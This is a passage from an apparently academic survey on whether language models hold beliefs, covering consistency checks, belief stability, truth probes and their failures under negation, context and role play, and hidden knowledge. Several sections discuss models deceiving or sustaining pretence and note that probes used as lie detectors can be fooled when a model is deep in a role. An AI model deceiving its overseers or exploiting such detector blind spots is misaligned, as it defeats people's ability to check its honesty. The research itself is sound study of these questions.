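Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed these consistency checks more often. The benchmark's accuracy scores give a rough minimum for the pass rates, because a model counts as accurate only if it has a consistent belief that is true. The minimum is rough because some examples supply the facts in the prompt and so need no neutral question. Accuracy was 82.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 78.6% for GPT-4o, but only 23.0% for a Llama model with one billion parameters. These models are now old, but Smolin and Wilder found the same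 trend with newer models and a different method.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence of a belief than it may seem, because the result can depend on which indirect questions the researchers choose. The Ardale model would answer "Yes" all three times if asked whether Venn is the mayor. If the indirect questions included "What office does Ruth Venn hold?", it would pass, and the researchers would record a belief that she is the mayor. If they included "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" instead, it would fail, and the researchers would record "no belief".

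### How well an answer holds up

A model's belief can also be fragile even when it answers a question consistently. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it named Jacob Palis after reading that six other AI agents had given that answer.

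Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer would hold up better if the model also knew related facts, which they call neighbours. They score a fact by multiplying how often the model gets it right by the geometric mean of how often it gets the neighbours right:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

For example, suppose a model always answers the main question correctly but answers the two neighbouring questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time. The score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

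They then compared high-scoring and low-scoring facts, all of which the model had answered with perfect or near-perfect consistency when asked about each one on its own. With a single piece of peer pressure, the Qwen model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed the same pattern. For a version of Qwen trained to think, accuracy fell by 11.3 points on the high-scoring facts and 22.6 points on the low-scoring ones.

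The score depends on correct answers, so it measures how well connected a model's knowledge is, more than how coherent its beliefs are. A model with a detailed but false picture of the Union's history could give perfectly coherent answers and still score close to zero. Measuring how stable false beliefs are would require neighbours chosen to fit the model's own answer.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) defines the stability of a model's belief in P as the share of propositions x, among those the model does not reject, for which it would still believe P given x. This definition applies to false beliefs as well as true ones. For example, a model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway may then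 be less stable, because that belief conflicts with a proposition the model has not rejected.

Dies and colleagues estimate the probabilities with probes rather than from answers. Across 12 models, a belief's own probability typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for statements about what drugs treat.

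To see whether stability mattered for behaviour, they paired beliefs of similar probability and had a user challenge each one three times. The model's confidence in its initial answer changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. It was entirely below zero in one and included zero in the other 24. Stability therefore seems to provide some information beyond credence, but it is not yet a reliable guide to how a particular model will respond to a challenge.

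### Training, deference and role play

*Are language models rational?* argues that some of the training that shapes a model's answers can also give it beliefs, so the answers may reveal beliefs and not just the training. If developers reward truthful answers, the model's internal states may acquire the function of being true, which distinguishes beliefs from other representations. On this view, a model trained only to predict text would lack such states, even if it gave the same answers. Human raters can reward only what they think is true, which is a difficulty for this argument. But people also form many of their beliefs by learning from teachers who can be wrong.

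Training is a more serious problem when it targets the consistency that researchers use as evidence, as it did in the experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues. This is less of a concern for Smolin and Wilder's hardest tests, because probably no one had trained the models to bet on Werewolf players in line with the probabilities they state. General training to act on stated probabilities could still have contributed to the results.

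Deference raises a different problem. When the Qwen model switched its answer to Jacob Palis, it may have been going along with the other agents or may have changed its mind. Agreement among six sources is normally some evidence, so changing its mind would not be unreasonable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly argue that in tests for lying, a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, in which case its false answer is honest. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding prompts that claim to present new evidence.

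Asking more questions can help separate the two possibilities. If the model has changed its mind about the vice-president, it should also change its bets and its answers to related questions, including questions from someone who doesn't care which name is right. If it is only deferring, it may give the agents' answer when asked directly but bet on Viana. More generally, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

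Models also play roles, often because a prompt tells them to. Smith and colleagues use an example from MASK to argue that it can be unclear whether a model is deceiving someone or acting as a deceptive character. Either way, what it says in the role is poor evidence of what it believes. A test by Ren and colleagues partly addresses this problem. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they used a follow-up designed to take it out of its role and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This supports using the neutral answer as the measure of belief, though it doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone.

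But the neutral setting may involve a role too, since MASK's neutral questions come with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) accept this and describe models as acting out characters whose beliefs may be more or less consistent. In one test, a model that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird counted as coherent only if it also agreed that blackbirds have wings. They acknowledge that such questions are a narrow way to study belief and that the consistency may not extend to other settings. Wilder raises the possibility in a blog post that each persona is a separate believer. If so, contradictions between personas are not evidence of incoherence, and researchers should infer a separate degree of belief for each persona.

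### A good predictor without a belief

Suppose a hospital spreadsheet adds up points for a patient's age, diabetes and blood pressure, converts the total into a probability, and recommends screening if the probability is above a chosen threshold. One number per patient perfectly predicts all the spreadsheet's outputs, yet few people would say that the spreadsheet believes anything. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

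Wilder agrees that predictability alone is not enough, and thinks the predictions must come from treating the system as at least roughly rational, so that what it does makes sense given what it believes and wants. This requirement rules out some predictable systems, such as a program that always prints "Yes", but the spreadsheet arguably meets it. The strongest models have a greater range than the spreadsheet. They assessed Werewolf players and took bets described in ordinary language with no change to their weights, while someone would have to rewrite the spreadsheet for it to do either. Predictions based on z also carried over from one task to another. Whether greater range means that a system really has beliefs, or only that it is useful to describe it as having them, depends on the theory of belief.

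A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the propositions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Keeling and Street note that a model could achieve this by imitating a well-calibrated person, in which case its probabilities would be useful but would not be its own credences. This is less of a worry if the credences we attribute to the model predict its decisions as well as its reports, because the model would then have to imitate how the person acts too. If it did so in every setting, it would be hard to tell from its behaviour how imitating the credences differed from having them.

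Deliberate pretence is harder to deal with. A model that consistently pretended to think Ruth Venn was the mayor would say "Yes" when asked whether she was, bet on her and state a high probability. A single number would predict all of this, but it would be the degree of belief the model was pretending to have. *Are language models rational?* accepts that its formula measures only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. Asking more questions will expose the pretence only if the model sometimes drops it, for example when keeping it up would put it at a disadvantage. If the model never drops it, researchers need evidence that does not come from its answers.

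## Reading belief from a model's internal states

Researchers can look for evidence of a model's beliefs in its activations as well as its answers. They usually use a probe like the one in the Ardale example. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about. Training a probe takes examples, but nobody has a list of what a language model believes. Researchers have therefore trained probes on what is true, or looked for patterns that any coherent set of beliefs should show. With either method, they may find a signal other than belief.

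### Training a probe on true and false sentences

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Collect sentences and label each as true or false. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true, for example, and "Rome is the name of a country" is false.
2. Feed each sentence to the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last word, because only those can reflect the whole sentence.
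3. Fit a classifier that turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, without access to the sentence itself.
4. Test the classifier on new sentences, preferably about a different subject.

The simplest common classifier is logistic regression:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The activations h₁ to hₙ come from the language model. Fitting finds the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b that minimise the sum of −log(score) over the true sentences and −log(1 − score) over the false ones. This pushes the scores of true sentences towards 1 and those of false sentences towards 0.

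Real models have thousands of activations per token, but two are enough to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the fitted weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −0.5. A sentence with activations 1.5 and 0.3 gives 2 × 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 2.2, and σ(2.2) is about 0.90, so the probe classifies the sentence as true. A sentence with activations 0.2 and 1.1 gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is about 0.23, so the probe classifies it as false.

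The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score rises as the activations move along it. Many researchers call this a truth direction. A mass-mean probe finds one without fitting, by taking the direction from the average activations for false sentences to the average for true ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no truth labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs made up of a sentence and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If a model represents one as true, it should represent the other as false, so their scores should add up to 1. Writing p⁺ for the score of the sentence and p⁻ for the score of its negation, the method looks for the probe with the lowest average loss:

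loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term penalises pairs whose scores don't add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect result by giving every sentence a score of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
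| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite verdicts, so CCS can sort sentences into two groups but can't identify which group is the true one. The table also shows why the scores aren't credences. A language model might have a credence of 0.6 that the earth is flat and 0.4 that it isn't, but the probe would have a lower loss with scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, conclude that CCS could at best reveal which sentences a model believes outright.

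### The negation test

Azaria and Mitchell trained an early set of truth probes in 2023, using a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters. Their data was 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, which made it harder for a probe to succeed by using patterns specific to one subject. When Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced the method with a larger Meta model, LLaMA 30b, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97% depending on the subject and layer.

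The statements contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right 81–83% of the time on the original scientific facts but only 37–41% on the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the facts whose negations they would test, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

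CCS had also looked promising. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80% and slightly better than that of the models' own answers. But GPT-J, the only model they tested of the type behind today's chatbots, averaged 62.1%. Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simple sentences and their negations and got a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50–57%. In two of the three layers they examined, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average score of at least 0.97 and sentences with "not" an average of at most 0.04. These scores almost minimize the loss, but the probe was only detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues had tried to hide this cue by subtracting each group's average activations, but this correction didn't work here.

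Later research offers an explanation for the supervised probes' failure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that a direction learned from affirmative sentences mixes two signals, one that follows truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the probe then reads

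a·t + b·t·s,

where a and b are the strengths of the two signals. This equals (a + b)t for affirmative sentences and (a − b)t for negated ones. If a and b are equal, the probe can only guess about negated sentences, and if b is larger, it gets them backwards. Affirmative training sentences can't reveal the problem, because for them the two signals always agree.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found such a reversal in a model's early layers. It measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts had a nearly perfect AUROC on other such facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4–10, so they scored the false sentence higher in almost every pair. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.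 Levinstein and Herrmann had tested only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, so they may have missed a better signal in other layers.

### Other properties that fit the same sentences

A probe that solves the negation problem may still detect something that correlates with truth rather than truth itself. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program may learn to recognise grass instead of cows, and nobody will notice until it is tested on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

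Truth probes are especially prone to this because their makers have to label the sentences correctly, so they can't use "We are morally responsible for our choices" or anything else seriously disputed. The remaining sentences are nearly all widely accepted if true and widely rejected if false, so a probe for "widely accepted" would do as well on them as a probe for "true". So would probes for "true and easy to check online", "accepted by scientists" or "found in textbooks". Mistaken labels can even make a probe for the wrong property score better than a probe for truth. For example, one of the scientific facts labelled true was that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly correct.

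CCS can use disputed sentences, but it has the same problem for another reason. Suppose a probe detects whether most people believe a sentence, and gives "The earth is flat" a score of 0.05 and "The earth is not flat" a score of 0.95. The scores add up to 1 and the loss is 0.0025. The formula doesn't favour truth over popularity. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that arbitrary probes can match the loss of any CCS probe (reported in Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024, *Truth-value judgment in language models*). Farquhar and colleagues also found that these unsupervised methods fail when truth isn't the most prominent difference between the sentences.

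Patterns in text give another reason to expect a signal that correlates with truth, whether or not the model has beliefs. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that truth directions can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Tracking which kind of text a sentence belongs to helps a model predict the next word, so a probe trained to detect truth could be detecting the kind of text instead of a belief.

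### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that the probe's classifications should mostly be correct on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. Researchers attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong would not help explain that. Similarly, someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that she is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. But researchers can apply this requirement only where they know the truth, and a representation of what is widely accepted, rather than what is true,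 would also meet it there.

Coherence requires a probe to be consistent and to work on a range of sentences. If it scores "Paris is in France" as true, it should score "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the verdict, because then there would be no answer to what the model believes. One advantage of this requirement is that researchers can test it without knowing the facts. For example, the probe should score either "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" or "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" as true and the other as false, and researchers can check this without knowing the number.

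The probe in the Ardale example has not yet been tested this way. A researcher could apply it to "Ruth Venn is not the mayor of Ardale" and "Tom Pell is the mayor of Ardale". If both also scored as true, the high score for Venn would be little evidence that the model believes she is the mayor. If both scored as false, the scores would be consistent with one another, but they could still reflect which name appears more often with the office.

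Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A direction that stands for truth in sentences about cities but for falsehood in sentences about numbers fails this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for a practical reason, which is that researchers want to use probes on questions they haven't labelled, and they can do so only if what worked on the labelled ones carries over. A model might instead track truth differently in different subjects, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. Uniformity isn't enough to show that a signal represents belief either, because a signal for "widely accepted" could be just as uniform.

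The remaining requirement, use, is that the model should rely on the representation as a believer relies on beliefs. A model that represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the advice gets worse. By itself, this test would also count representations that aren't beliefs, such as the representation of "people" as plural that a model uses when it continues with "are" instead of "is". Use is also hard to test because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. More true beliefs would help an honest model inform people and a deceptive model mislead them.

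A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that this is likely for linear probes fitted by ordinary least squares with no penalty on large weights. Such probes tend to put most of their weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary, where chance patterns in the training data look informative. Swapping activations along these directions doesn't change the model's output as it should if the model used them. Researchers can check a signal by looking for it in a fresh sample of prompts, where a real one should reappear. Adding a penalty removes this bias but doesn't guarantee that the probe finds a direction the model uses.

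Even all four requirements together may not rule out every rival interpretation. A model could well use a representation of what people widely accept, because it helps predict what they write, and that representation could also be accurate, coherent and uniform. The requirements rule out considerably more rivals than accuracy alone does, but researchers still have to think of rivals and test for them.

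### How well models meet the requirements

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four. They trained linear probes, with controls, on language models' residual stream (the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to) and on single attention heads (the components of each layer's attention mechanism). Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets, was only moderate.

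The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think these fit some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of what it does. The case for reading beliefs from internal states is much stronger than it was in 2023, when probes failed on sentences containing "not". But the results were weakest on consistency, which is needed to say what a model believes about a given matter. A probe that classifies statements about Ruth Venn inconsistently is little help in deciding whether the model thinks she is the mayor, even if the probe is accurate on average.

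Dies and colleagues report better coherence for their probes, which they used to measure how stable beliefs are. They scored two statements and a conditional that combined them in the form "Given x, P". In theory these scores constrain one another. They were rarely exactly consistent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was only 0.015 to 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the subject. Some of this consistency may come from the probes, because the researchers trained the probe for conditionals on labels that already followed a consistent logic.

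Evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the truth direction differed even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a more recent proposal by Ying and colleagues that models have a range of truth directions, some general and others specific to one subject. This would reconcile the results, since a probe trained on varied data would tend to pick up the general directions, while one trained only on cities could rely on a direction that doesn't work for other subjects. The two probes might then give different verdicts on a claim about the mayor of Ardale, and uniformity alone wouldn't be enough to determine which verdict was the model's belief.

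Many probes also classify every statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that such a probe can classify a statement with high confidence even when it is neither true nor false. Dies and colleagues used a probe with a third category, "neither", which they counted as suspended belief. This category is useful in the Ardale case, where the model may have no view.

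### How context changes the reading

So far the probes have read each sentence without any surrounding text. A believer should respond to new evidence, so some change in the readings is desirable when other text comes before a sentence.

Schouten and colleagues measured how premises change a probe's score for a claim in small Llama 2 and OLMo models. One item asked when New York has its shortest period of daylight. After the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, the probe scored the claim that "June" is the correct answer. A logistic probe trained on claims without premises gave an average score of 0.50 to claims alone, 0.78 to claims after supporting premises, and 0.24 to claims after contradicting premises. But an unrelated premise, or one replaced with random characters, moved the score about as much as a relevant one did. When the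 probe was trained on claims with premises, these irrelevant premises moved the score a little over half as much as relevant ones.

The same study distinguishes believing a premise from going along with it. If a prompt contradicts something the model takes to be true, the model could treat the prompt as correct or rely on its own view. Training OLMo to follow instructions made the readings in its later layers depend more on the claims in the prompt. A high score in such a context may therefore mean only that the sentence follows from those claims.

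A conversation can reverse a probe's readings. Lampinen and colleagues asked Gemma 3, Google's 27-billion-parameter model, yes/no questions and read its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". At first, a probe cleanly separated factual answers from non-factual ones. Then they told the model that it was opposite day and it should answer everything with the opposite of the truth. After a few examples, the probe scored the non-factual answers as more factual than the factual ones. It had apparently learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which outside the game was nearly always the factual one.

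Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to follow the facts in both. They tested it on a scripted conversation in which a model makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Readings for basic science stayed roughly the same, but those for chakra questions reversed. The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general facts and from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even on similar topics.

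Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its knowledge or beliefs hadn't fundamentally changed. If so, the probe was measuring what counts as factual within the role. That would make a probe less reliable as a lie detector, since a model deep in a role could say something false that the probe would score as factual. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in a 4-billion one, so it may not go away as models grow.

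Role-play doesn't always have such a large effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models take on 15 historical characters, including Darwin and Aristotle. They compared falsehoods the character would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. When the prompt described the character, the accepted falsehoods scored higher relative to the rejected ones for all 15 characters, but the models largely kept their original separation of true from false. Even after a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on answers written in character, the accepted falsehoods moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

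The studies used different models and topics, and they took their readings at different points in the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues scored a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own "Yes" or "No" after a conversation that had led up to it. Placement alone probably doesn't explain their different results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn. For now, a reading from one kind of conversation is weak evidence about another kind.

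### Tracking truth and tracking belief

When researchers train a probe on labels that record whether each sentence is true, the probe learns to predict the facts. These labels match the language model's beliefs, assuming it has any, only where the model is right. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The sentence is false, but a given model may still believe it. In that case, the label "false" trains the probe to output the opposite of the belief it is meant to detect.

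Suppose a model has beliefs about 1,000 training sentences and 900 of those beliefs are correct. A probe that read them perfectly would be 90% accurate. If the activations also contained another signal that matched the labels 93% of the time, fitting would favour that signal, and the resulting probe would score higher even though it didn't read the model's beliefs. If 995 of the beliefs were correct instead, a probe that read them and a probe that closely matched the labels would differ on so few sentences that their accuracy would be almost the same.

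Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with an investor whose uncle gives stock tips that are reliably wrong. The investor makes excellent forecasts by assuming the opposite of whatever the uncle predicts. These forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own bad predictions. A probe can be like the investor, with a language model as the uncle. The probe is trained for its own accuracy and will extract whatever information helps, including information that the model itself treats differently.

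The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it can misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third condition redundant for belief, since any representation of truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value. It is still a useful reminder to check how a signal behaves when the model makes mistakes. People act on their false beliefs as readily as on their true ones, so a signal that stays correct whenever the model is wrong behaves less like a belief than one that is wrong in the same cases.

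Some probes stay correct when the model is wrong. For each of 15 models, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) took the half of the items on which the model was most confident and tested whether a probe was a better guide to the truth than the model's own confidence. The models' error rate on these items ranged from 12% in a set of simple factual statements to 39% in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. On the simple statements, a logistic probe was the better guide for all 15 models and a mass-mean probe for 11, so these probes were picking up more than the model's confidence. That could be a sign of hidden knowledge, or the probes could be using information that plays no part in what the model believes.

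Other probes make the same mistakes as the model, even though their training labels were correct. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that conflicted with what the model said elsewhere, then let the model continue writing to see whether it would retract them. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the dataset.

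Yang and Jia then applied a probe trained on right and wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions. It was poor at telling the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would retract, which it gave low scores. A measure of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction much less well. Shifting the activations along a similar direction to the probe's changed how often the models retracted answers. Yang and Jia conclude that the probe reads the model's "momentary belief" while it is answering, which can differ from what it says in reply to a separate question.

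This is good evidence that training a probe on truth labels doesn't always produce a truth detector. What a probe picks up also seems to depend on who wrote the text the model is processing. The confident models in the earlier comparison were judging statements written by someone else, whereas Yang and Jia's were processing their own answers. A model that has just written "Hillary Clinton" may carry a signal that marks the answer as acceptable, which could mask the information about her birthplace.

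### Designs that could tell them apart

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines the probing task by assuming that the model already represents the feature, so it doesn't settle whether that representation exists. To find out whether a probe detects belief, researchers need sentences for which belief, truth and the other properties the probe might be detecting predict different results.

| Sentence | True | Widely accepted | Accepted by the model |
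|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar fact that the model has learned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A popular misconception that the model rejects | No | Yes | No |
| An obscure fact that the model gets wrong | Yes | No | No |
| An obscure falsehood that the model accepts | No | No | Yes |

Most training sets consist almost entirely of sentences like the one in the top row and their false counterparts, which don't distinguish between the candidates. The bottom row is the most informative because a probe for truth or popularity should give an obscure falsehood a low score, while a probe for belief should give it a high score if the model accepts it. Sturgeon and colleagues' comparison is partly like this, because all the statements were false and only the character's attitude to them varied. However, they acknowledge that their probes may instead track how likely a statement is to appear, and a claim that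 Darwin would have accepted is more likely to appear in text written in his voice.

Another possible explanation for a probe's success is that it detects the model's next word. If a model answers every training question truthfully, the correct answer and the answer it is about to give are always the same, so a probe can't learn to distinguish them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends including cases where the model has to deceive, and varying which symbol stands for which answer so that "Yes" doesn't always go with truth. Lampinen and colleagues used their opposite-day prompts for the same purpose.

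Filling in the last column of the table requires evidence, independent of the probe, of what the model accepts. A single answer is too unreliable. Smolin and Wilder's method provides better evidence because it infers a degree of belief from many likelihood judgments, bets and decisions. Researchers could estimate this degree of belief for a large set of sentences, select those where it is far from the truth, and test whether the probe's scores track the model's decisions or the facts. They could also train a second probe on the inferred degrees of belief and compare it with one trained on true labels. If both probes gave the model's mistakes the same scores, the choice of labels would matter less than it seems to.

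This makes the probe depend on the behaviour it was supposed to help check. That need not be a problem, because researchers could validate a probe where a model has no apparent reason to mislead anyone, and then apply it where the model does have one. This is safe only to the extent that the signal is stable across the two settings, and the conversation about chakras shows that it can reverse within a few turns. The validation would therefore have to include long conversations, roles and instructions to deceive, and researchers would need some independent way of knowing what the model believed in each.

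## When internal states and answers disagree

Several research teams have found language models that give a wrong answer while a probe on their activations identifies the right one. Whether such a model believes the right answer, as the probe result may suggest, depends on why the probe and the answer disagree, and there are several possible reasons.

### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, give each answer a score, and calculate

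K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score does.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

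| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When each answer is scored by the model's probability of generating it, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. When the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct, "Volvo Buses" beat three wrong answers and tied with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" beat two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all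 four wrong ones, so K is 1.

K depends only on the order of the scores. All six probe scores are below 0.5, so anyone using this probe to classify answers as true or false would reject the correct ones too. A model can therefore have perfect knowledge in this sense and still have a low credence in the right answer.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three open-weight models, Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.7 rather than 0.5. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the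 model to judge a proposed answer, so some knowledge that seems hidden when a model generates answers appears when it is asked to check them.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers counted only questions where no version of the correct answer had appeared and the model gave the standard version a probability below 1%. These answers were of little practical use because the model did not generate them. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had included the missing correct answers.

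A preference for likely answers cannot explain the probe's results. The researchers trained it on questions that the model had answered correctly with its most likely answer, and paired that answer with a less likely wrong one. If the probe had just learned to favour likely answers, it would have ranked the never-generated ones near the bottom. An effect of wording is harder to rule out. The correct answers in the training set matched the dataset's own wording, as did the correct answers that the researchers added to the test, so a learned preference for that wording could explain some of the 9%. Adding wrong names from the same dataset to the test would be a good way to check this.

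### Right answers that a model seldom chooses

Some models do produce the right answer, but only occasionally. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. For Mistral 7B, the probe made little difference on trivia questions that the model usually got right, but it raised accuracy by 30–40 points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. In one such group, the model gave the same wrong answer to each question at least half the time and the right answer at least once.

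The signal of whether a response was correct was strongest at the words that stated the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, a probe at these words ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 85% of the time, compared with 71% for a probe on the last word of the response.

These probes transferred poorly between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but they seldom beat a simple measure based only on the model's output scores for the words of the answer. The exceptions were mainly between datasets that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers conclude that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a type of task. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) identifies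 the training labels as another cause. A model's correct and incorrect answers often differ in length or phrasing, and a probe can learn those differences instead. Once the labels were balanced so that an answer's text alone did not predict whether it was correct, probes transferred between datasets. Poor transfer is therefore weaker evidence that models have many separate truth signals than it seemed in 2024.

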